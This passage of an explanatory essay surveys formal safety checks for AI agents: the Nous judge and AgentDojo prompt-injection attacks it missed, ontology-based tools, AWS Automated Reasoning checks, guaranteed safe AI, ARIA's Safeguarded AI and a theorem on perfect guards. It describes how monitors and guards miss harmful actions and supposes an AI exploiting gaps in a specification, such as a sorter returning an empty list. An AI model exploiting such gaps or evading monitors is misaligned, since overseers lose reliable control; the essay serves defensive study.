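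The researchers then ran Nous for 11 days beside a company's existing rule-based system, without letting it block any calls. The two systems gave the same result on 99.47 percent of 30,204 calls. Most calls were presumably harmless, which made high agreement easy to reach, so the disagreements are more informative. Nous flagged 157 calls that the older system had passed and that the developers considered harmful, and it wrongly flagged 4. But the reviewing developer checked only a sample of the 157 and already knew how Nous had classified them.

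Many of the attacks that Nous missed on AgentDojo were payments or messages that looked legitimate on their own. Recognising them requires information about what the user asked the agent to do, such as whom to pay. When Zhang and Jiang added the user's goal to the judge's prompt, detection fell to 8.3 percent, but they tested only 12 tasks, far too few to show that the added information caused the drop. They estimate that a system built to compare the goal with the action could catch 40 to 60 percent, but they have not built it.

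### Building the constraints into the tools

Another approach is to make the tool reject invalid actions. In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) had language models turn chemistry ontologies into tools. An agent then used these tools to record how chemists had made certain cage-like molecules, and it could add facts to the database only through them.

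In one case, a paper described heating a mixture at "120 C". The agent called the tool for recording a temperature and entered "C" as the unit. The ontology permits only "degree Celsius" and "kelvin", so the tool rejected the entry and returned the two permitted values. The agent tried again with "degree Celsius", and the tool created the record.

The researchers compared the agent's records of 30 papers with 6,705 hand-annotated items. The overall F1 score was 0.826. When they switched off the checks and their error messages, the score for procedure steps fell from 0.843 to 0.572, mainly because more steps were missing or incomplete. Explicit constraints therefore helped the agent finish its work as well as keep out bad entries.

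The constraints could not show whether an entry was true. If the agent had typed 210 instead of 120 for a temperature, the tool would have accepted it because both are valid values. Of the 5,082 step details that the agent recorded, 857 did not match the annotations. All 393 chemicals that it recorded were right, but it missed 282 others. Zhou and colleagues attribute these omissions to papers that name the same substance in different ways, which is a grounding problem.

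The tools also enforce only the formal axioms of each ontology, which become checks in the code. The English comments become guidance in the agent's instructions so, as in Cyc and SUMO, anything that an editor explained only in a comment is not enforced.

This test measured accurate record-keeping, not harm, but the same design could be applied to preventing harm. A payment tool could offer only approved payees, just as some hospitals leave the spinal route off the menu for vincristine. The agent then could not propose a payment to anyone else unless it had another tool for moving money.

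### An ontology in the prompt

An ontology can also serve as reference material for an agent, without any check on what the agent does. Luong Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, tested this with 50 business tasks in five industries. They ran each task three times under four conditions on three language models, which makes 1,800 runs. The average scores for Claude Sonnet 4 were:

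| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| No background information | 0.58 |
| Plain paragraphs taken from the ontology's source documents | 0.83 |
| The structured ontology | 0.77 |
| The structured ontology, with a second model rating the answer | 0.80 |

The ontology clearly improved the answers, especially on figures such as the normal range for a business measure. But plain text worked about as well, and no difference between the two was statistically significant for this model. The extra material sometimes made answers worse. On a question about a security standard for payment cards, the score fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.42. Another instance of Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers against reference answers drawn from the same ontology, so the scores partly measure agreement with it.

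This is evidence about accuracy, and an agent can know a rule without following it. No condition stopped or changed an answer, since the rating in the last row did not affect what the model wrote. Luong Tuan and Sanyal propose checking answers with a reasoner in future but warn that turning free text into OWL is error-prone.

### Amazon's checks on what a chatbot tells people

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a product of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, language models turn it into logical rules and a list of variables, and the customer reviews and tests the result. The product then compares a chatbot's answers with the rules. It mainly checks statements, but it has to ground text much as a check on actions would.

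AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* gives an example about parental leave. An employee who has worked full-time for two years asks whether they are eligible, and the chatbot answers yes. The software translates the exchange into two premises and a claim:

```
premises:  isFullTime = true,  tenureMonths = 24
claim:     eligibleForParentalLeave = true
```

If the handbook grants leave to everyone who has worked full-time for a year, the claim follows from the premises and the answer is valid. If the handbook also requires written notice, the answer is true only under a condition that the chatbot left out. The software distinguishes seven results:

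| Result | Meaning | What AWS recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the premises and rules | Send the answer |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules | Rewrite it and check again |
| Satisfiable | The claim is true only under further conditions | Add the conditions or ask about them |
| Impossible | The premises or the rules contradict each other | Ask the user to clarify |
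| Translation ambiguous | The translating models disagreed | Ask the user to clarify |
| Too complex | The logic exceeds the product's limits | Simplify it, or say that it could not be verified |
| No translations | Nothing matched the policy's variables | Send it unchecked, or use another safeguard |

This is more informative than a plain yes or no, and the software also lists the rules behind a valid or invalid result. But it never blocks anything itself, so the customer's application has to read the result and act on it. If a developer has not marked the text for checking, the check can fail to run without producing an error, so AWS tells developers to confirm in each response that it ran.

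AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the customer's rules. The guarantee applies only after the text has been translated into formal logic. AWS's documentation gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the translation drops the word "fake", and the software may call the claim valid without any error in its logic.

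Several language models produce translations, and the software compares them to detect ambiguity. Ambiguity remains a practical difficulty. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a tool that rewrites variable descriptions for customers who often get ambiguous translations. AWS also advises that automated reasoning needs precise rules and does not suit subjective decisions that require human judgment.

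### Why grounding limits the whole check

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 harmful actions. The rules cover 80 percent of them, and the software grounds 90 percent of the covered ones correctly. The share that the check catches is

$$0.8\times0.9=0.72$$

So it catches 720. Of the others, 200 get through because no rule covers them and 80 because the software feeds the wrong symbols to a correct rule. Writing rules for every possible harm would raise the total to 900 at most, and proving that the rules are logically sound would not raise it.

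Grounding usually matters more than this, because most rules need several facts. If a rule depends on the recipient, the type of file and the user's role, and the software gets each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, it gets all three right only 73 percent of the time. The check would then catch 583 of the 1,000 harmful actions. It would miss 217 because of grounding errors, more than the 200 it would miss because no rule covers them.

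Some symbols can be grounded more accurately than others. A payment call already contains a field for the amount, so software can read it almost without error. Judgments about language are harder. Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2026), in *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers to assign text to classes in an ontology. Accuracy was 94 percent for whether a text was emotional, 75 percent for whether it was positive, negative or neutral, and 66 percent for which of six levels of English it used. A rule about upsetting messages would need symbols like these. If it used the first two and their errors were independent, both would be right about 70 percent of the time. Current language models could probably do better.

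A developer can choose whether grounding errors tend to allow harmful actions or delay harmless ones. Nous's fixed rules allow any action they do not match, so a grounding error can let a harmful action through. SecureGARD delays an action until it has verified the required facts, so if it fails to recognise a valid recipient, it holds up a harmless email. SecureGARD's approach is safer, but a dangerous action is still ready to run at once if the software misclassifies it as a kind that has no requirements.

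Some facts are not available when the check runs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot that plans to visit three rooms. A check on the plan can confirm that the visits avoid rest periods. It cannot show that one room has since become off limits because of a medical procedure, or that the robot will move safely along a dim corridor. Bensalem and colleagues therefore call for separate checks on the plan, the surroundings and the movement. The probabilities again multiply, so if each condition holds 95 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones do, all three hold about 86 percent of the time.

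This is a good argument for checking again as new facts arrive. It gives less support to the paper's stronger claim that a safe system needs at least these three layers, since an agent that only files documents has no movements to check.

### Which rules suit such a check

Explicit checks work best when the relevant facts are already in the tool call or in a record that the agent cannot change.

| Property | What the software compares | What people have to maintain |
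|---|---|---|
| Permission | The action and the user's role | An up-to-date list of roles |
| Ownership | The file's recorded owner and the person asking for it | Correct ownership records |
| Order of steps | The steps completed and the steps required | A reliable log |
| Amount | The number in the call and a limit | A sensible limit |

To check the rule "no payment above €5,000 without a manager's approval", a program needs the amount, the approval and a record that the approval came before the payment. As with drug-interaction rules, people have already made the judgment about harm, so the program can apply the rule to every payment.

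Deception is much harder to put into a rule of this kind. Suppose an agent truthfully tells a customer that a heater passed its fire test, but leaves out that it failed two other tests. Checking the statement against the company's records would show that it is accurate. To detect the deception, the software would have to predict what the customer will conclude from the message and which omitted facts would change that conclusion.

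Whether a message causes distress depends on the reader. A message that a biopsy result is ready may relieve one patient and terrify another, even though the action, type of recipient and permission are the same. A rule can use a learned model's estimate of how people usually react, but the check is then only as reliable as the model.

Accurate information can also do harm if the person who receives it intends to misuse it. An employee who is permitted to use the staff directory might ask an agent for a colleague's home address in order to stalk them. SecureGARD's rule against actions outside the user's request would not help, because the harmful action is the one the user requested. Nous looks for harm to the organisation that runs the agent, but the victim here is the colleague.

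Simple rules can still limit the damage from such misuse. A company can keep home addresses out of the directory that the agent searches, or require a second person to approve each lookup. Neither rule requires the software to recognise a stalker, but both make some legitimate requests slower or impossible.

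## Formal safety specifications and what can be proved

A rule that a second person must approve each address lookup covers one kind of action in one company. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, looked for constraints that would work in any setting. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They wanted a planning program, which works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, to reject harmful plans even when its user ordered them.

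### "Don't disturb" and "restore"

In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 percent, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files. A `dont-disturb` constraint can prevent this by naming a condition that no action may make false. If the plan takes the world from a starting state $W_0$ through the states $W_1$ to $W_n$, the constraint on condition $C$ requires that

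$$\text{if } W_0\models C\theta\ \text{ then }\ W_j\models C\theta\quad\text{for every } j$$

Here $\models$ means that the condition holds in that state, and $\theta$ fills in particular things, such as the name of a file. To protect files without a backup, the user writes:

```
dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )
```

In English, if an item is on tape or still exists as a file, the agent must keep it so. Now suppose the planner considers deleting `paper.tex`:

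1. The deletion has one relevant effect, which is that `paper.tex` is no longer a file.
2. The planner compares this effect with the constraint and finds a violation unless the file is on tape. It is not.
3. The planner could ignore the effect if it were already true at the start, but the file exists. It could also prevent an effect that occurs only under some condition, but a deletion always removes the file.
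4. Two options remain. The planner can copy the file to tape first, or it can drop the deletion and look for another way to free space. If no safe plan exists, the agent refuses the order.

The check is fast. An action with 5 effects and a set of constraints with 100 conditions need about 500 comparisons.

A `restore` constraint is weaker, because the condition only has to hold again when the plan ends. With `restore(compressed(f))`, the agent may uncompress old mail to search it, as long as it compresses the mail again afterwards. In Weld and Etzioni's ranking, a `dont-disturb` constraint overrides the user's order, and the order overrides a `restore` constraint.

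This choice matters in surgery. A `dont-disturb` constraint on intact skin would forbid every operation. A `restore` constraint would allow a surgeon's incision if the surgeon closed it, but it would also allow a stabbing if the attacker stitched up the wound.

### Harms that the constraints leave out

Both constraints compare later states with the state at the time of the order. They do not protect a condition that is already false, so if other people can already read one of a user's private files, the agent does not have to hide it. A practical advantage is that an agent can satisfy every constraint by doing nothing, so the constraints can never contradict one another.

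It also means that inaction never counts as harm, although Asimov's law covers inaction. Weld and Etzioni consider extending the constraints to what other people do, so that the agent would step in when a user was about to delete the only copy of a file. But the agent does not know what those people are trying to achieve, so it might tidy a kitchen while someone was still cooking. It might also refuse useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers.

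A safety specification can also fail to rule out waste. An agent making an omelette has to break some eggs, but it does some harm if it breaks forty. Requiring it to use as few eggs as possible may force the planner to compare every workable plan, which is much slower than finding one acceptable plan.

The method also assumes that the agent knows the starting state completely, that only the agent changes the world, and that each action has a predictable effect. It therefore cannot represent a one-in-a-million chance of injury. If the backup record is wrong, the planner will delete the only copy of the file, which is a grounding error. The constraints also cannot express trade-offs, such as losing one worthless file to save a thousand valuable ones.

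Weld and Etzioni list most of these gaps themselves and do not claim to have found the right definition of harm. They also considered making the agent prove, in a richer logic, that each action was harmless, but rejected this because the computation was intractable.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Thirty years later, David Dalrymple and colleagues put proofs of this kind at the centre of a research proposal called guaranteed safe AI. In this proposal, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of a bad outcome instead of a promise that none will occur.

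A toy example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an AI system controls a power grid, and $x_t$ is how far the grid's frequency is from its target at second $t$, in hertz. In the world model, the controller halves this deviation every second, while changes in demand add or subtract up to 0.1:

$$x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t+d_t,\qquad |d_t|\le 0.1$$

The safety specification is that the deviation never exceeds 0.3. If the deviation is at most 0.2 now, then a second later it is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. This proves that a grid that starts within 0.2 stays within 0.2 forever under any demand the model allows, which no finite number of tests could establish.

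The grid can be unsafe even if the proof is correct. The world model left out power station failures, and one that shifts the frequency by 0.3 can bring the deviation to 0.4. The controller may also hold the frequency steady by cutting off a district that contains a hospital, which the specification does not forbid.

The proposal's supporters acknowledge both problems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach among its priorities but describes verifiable world models as "challenging to construct". Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, writes that as proof search expands, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to audit carefully. In *Safeguarded AI*, she also treats it as an open problem how to make the choice of acceptable risks legitimate to the people it affects.

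Ammann's example specification caps the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues criticised this baseline in medicine. For the power grid, doing nothing might mean a blackout, and even a poor controller would look safe by comparison.

### Objections and replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers work directly on which threats they are worried about.

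Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it would be hard to give a program accurate enough data about a particular situation. Dickson therefore doubts that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by an author of the proposal, calls these the two most substantive critiques. Defenders of the approach have two main replies. They say the verifier need not produce a strict proof, because a calculation that converges on the right probability at a known rate also counts. They also argue that testing against familiar attacks will no longer be enough, because powerful AI systems may search for every weakness in a design.

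The second reply is a good reason to want proofs, but it does not answer the objection about world models. An attacker who looks for every weakness will also look for whatever the model omits. As a partial remedy, Ammann's programme includes monitoring the running system for observations that do not fit the model. In the grid example, a monitor could detect a shift of 0.3 and switch to a backup controller. But if the deviation was already 0.2 when the power station failed, the frequency would leave the safe range before the backup could act.

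### The British programme in 2026

The largest programme described here is Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA is backing it with £59 million, according to the agency's *Funded projects*. When the programme began in 2024, it aimed to demonstrate useful AI under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

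Both plans have changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) is an interview with Dalrymple, then the programme's director. Dalrymple had planned to fund a team to train specialised AI for the work, but ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA cancelled that part of the plan and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs.

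Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end at the end of 2027. Much of the tooling is general, and later applications may include power grids and medical devices.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because its specifications are easier to write. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as water systems. Its specification might require that no message reach a pump without a valid signature. An engineer can write this rule without defining harm, just as a hospital can ban a dangerous drug combination. But an employee with a valid signature could still send a command that contaminates the water.

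As a precedent, Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American defence programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But larger systems took far more work to verify.

### When AI writes the proofs

AI is now reducing that work. AI systems write proofs of major open problems in mathematics in a form that a program such as Lean can check step by step.

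A reader who trusts Lean has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but does not have to trust the AI system or follow the whole argument. Specialists can usually make this check because mathematical definitions are precise. No world model is needed, because the theorem is about mathematical objects rather than a power station that may fail.

A safety proof about harm needs a specification and a world model, and better proof search supplies neither. It may even make a weak specification more dangerous. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But the system can still exploit what the specification omits. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and Lean will accept a proof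 that it does.

AI can help people find such gaps by generating unusual cases to test whether the specification gives the right answer. Ammann's programme funds tools for this. Translating informal intentions and policies into verifiable form is harder to complete, and Bensalem and colleagues list it as an open problem, although they report that one system, Agent-C, perfectly followed rules about the order of actions in tests on retail and airline tasks.

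*The Singapore Consensus* suggests why with an example. A physicist can write down how to steer a rocket, but not how they recognise their own mother. Limits on payments can be written down like the steering method, while recognising that a message will humiliate someone seems closer to recognising one's mother.

So for harm, the specification and the world model now look harder than the proof, though some proofs are still difficult. Ammann warns that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. The programme's alternative is to have AI search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that implies the property and is much easier to check than to find. The 0.2 limit in the grid example serves as a certificate, since anyone can confirm it with one line of arithmetic.

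### When a perfect guard exists

Jarrold argued that nobody can formally verify common sense because its requirements are vague. The theorem in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) concerns policies that are precise. The paper treats a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always returns either "block" or "pass". A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine, in finite time, whether any given output is forbidden.

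The theorem assumes that the language model can produce every finite string of text. In that case, a perfect guard, one that stops everything forbidden and nothing else, is possible if and only if the policy is decidable.

Half of the proof is immediate, because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other half, suppose someone has a perfect guard and wants to know whether a string $w$ is forbidden:

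1. Try every combination of prompt and random seed in turn until the model outputs $w$. The search always ends, because the model can produce every string.
2. Give the guard that prompt and $w$.
3. The guard is perfect and $w$ is a real output for that prompt, so the verdict is correct.

These steps work for any string, so they form an algorithm that decides the policy. If no such algorithm exists, there can be no perfect guard.

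A guard for an undecidable policy must misclassify infinitely many outputs. If it misclassified only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would turn it into an algorithm that decides the policy. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

A finite list of banned phrases is a decidable policy, since a program can read through the output once and look for them. An undecidable policy is to forbid any program that would delete the user's files when run. To see why, take an arbitrary program P and write a new one:

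> Simulate P without carrying out any of its actions. If P finishes, delete the user's files.

The new program deletes the files if and only if P finishes. A guard that always judged such programs correctly could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm solves it.

Restricting the allowed programs can make the policy decidable again. If every program must stop within a time limit that can be calculated from its text, a guard can run it in isolation for that long and see what it does. Another option is to check actions as they happen. A monitor that can see and stop every action can block each deletion without predicting anything, much like the checks between an agent and its tools. But if the harm lies in a file that the program writes for someone else to run, the monitor has to predict what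 that file will do, which is the original problem.

Text can also harm people through what it leads them to do. Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for an imaginary reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They add that the theorem is not about persuasion, because real people do not follow instructions this way.

### Error rates, attackers and intentions

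Real language models usually have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many strings. A perfect guard therefore exists in principle, because a table could list every forbidden output. That table could be enormous, since 30 symbols and a limit of 100 characters allow about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings of the full length. A much smaller guard might also be perfect, but for an undecidable policy no general method can produce the right guard from the length limit alone.

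The theorem also sets no minimum for how often a guard makes mistakes in practice. Suppose a million outputs account for 99.9 percent of what a model produces. A guard that passed only the permitted outputs on that list would let nothing forbidden through and would wrongly block an output less than 0.1 percent of the time. But someone has to work out which of the million outputs are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do that for every possible list.

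A low average error rate gives little protection against people who look for the errors. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the user is an attacker, $\sigma$ is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and $\lambda$ is the smallest loss this causes. If 1 user in 10,000 is an attacker, half of the attacks succeed, and each success causes a loss of at least €20,000, the expected loss is at least €1 per use. A service with a million uses a day would then have an expected loss of at least €1 million a day, even if the guard is almost always right for everyone else.

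Amer and colleagues therefore recommend replacing rules of the form "the system must never output X", where X depends on meaning or effect, with a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated attacker. This is good advice for anyone buying a guard model, because they can test the model against that rate.

None of this shows whether a policy captures what its authors intended. The theorem assumes a complete set of forbidden outputs, and nobody has such a set for "harm" because the term has open texture. A perfectly enforced list of banned phrases still lets through the same dangerous instructions when they are reworded.

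Amer and colleagues also warn that extra blocking can cause harm, since a blocked output may contain a warning or a remedy. A guard that blocked every mention of an overdose would enforce its rule perfectly but would also block advice to call an ambulance.
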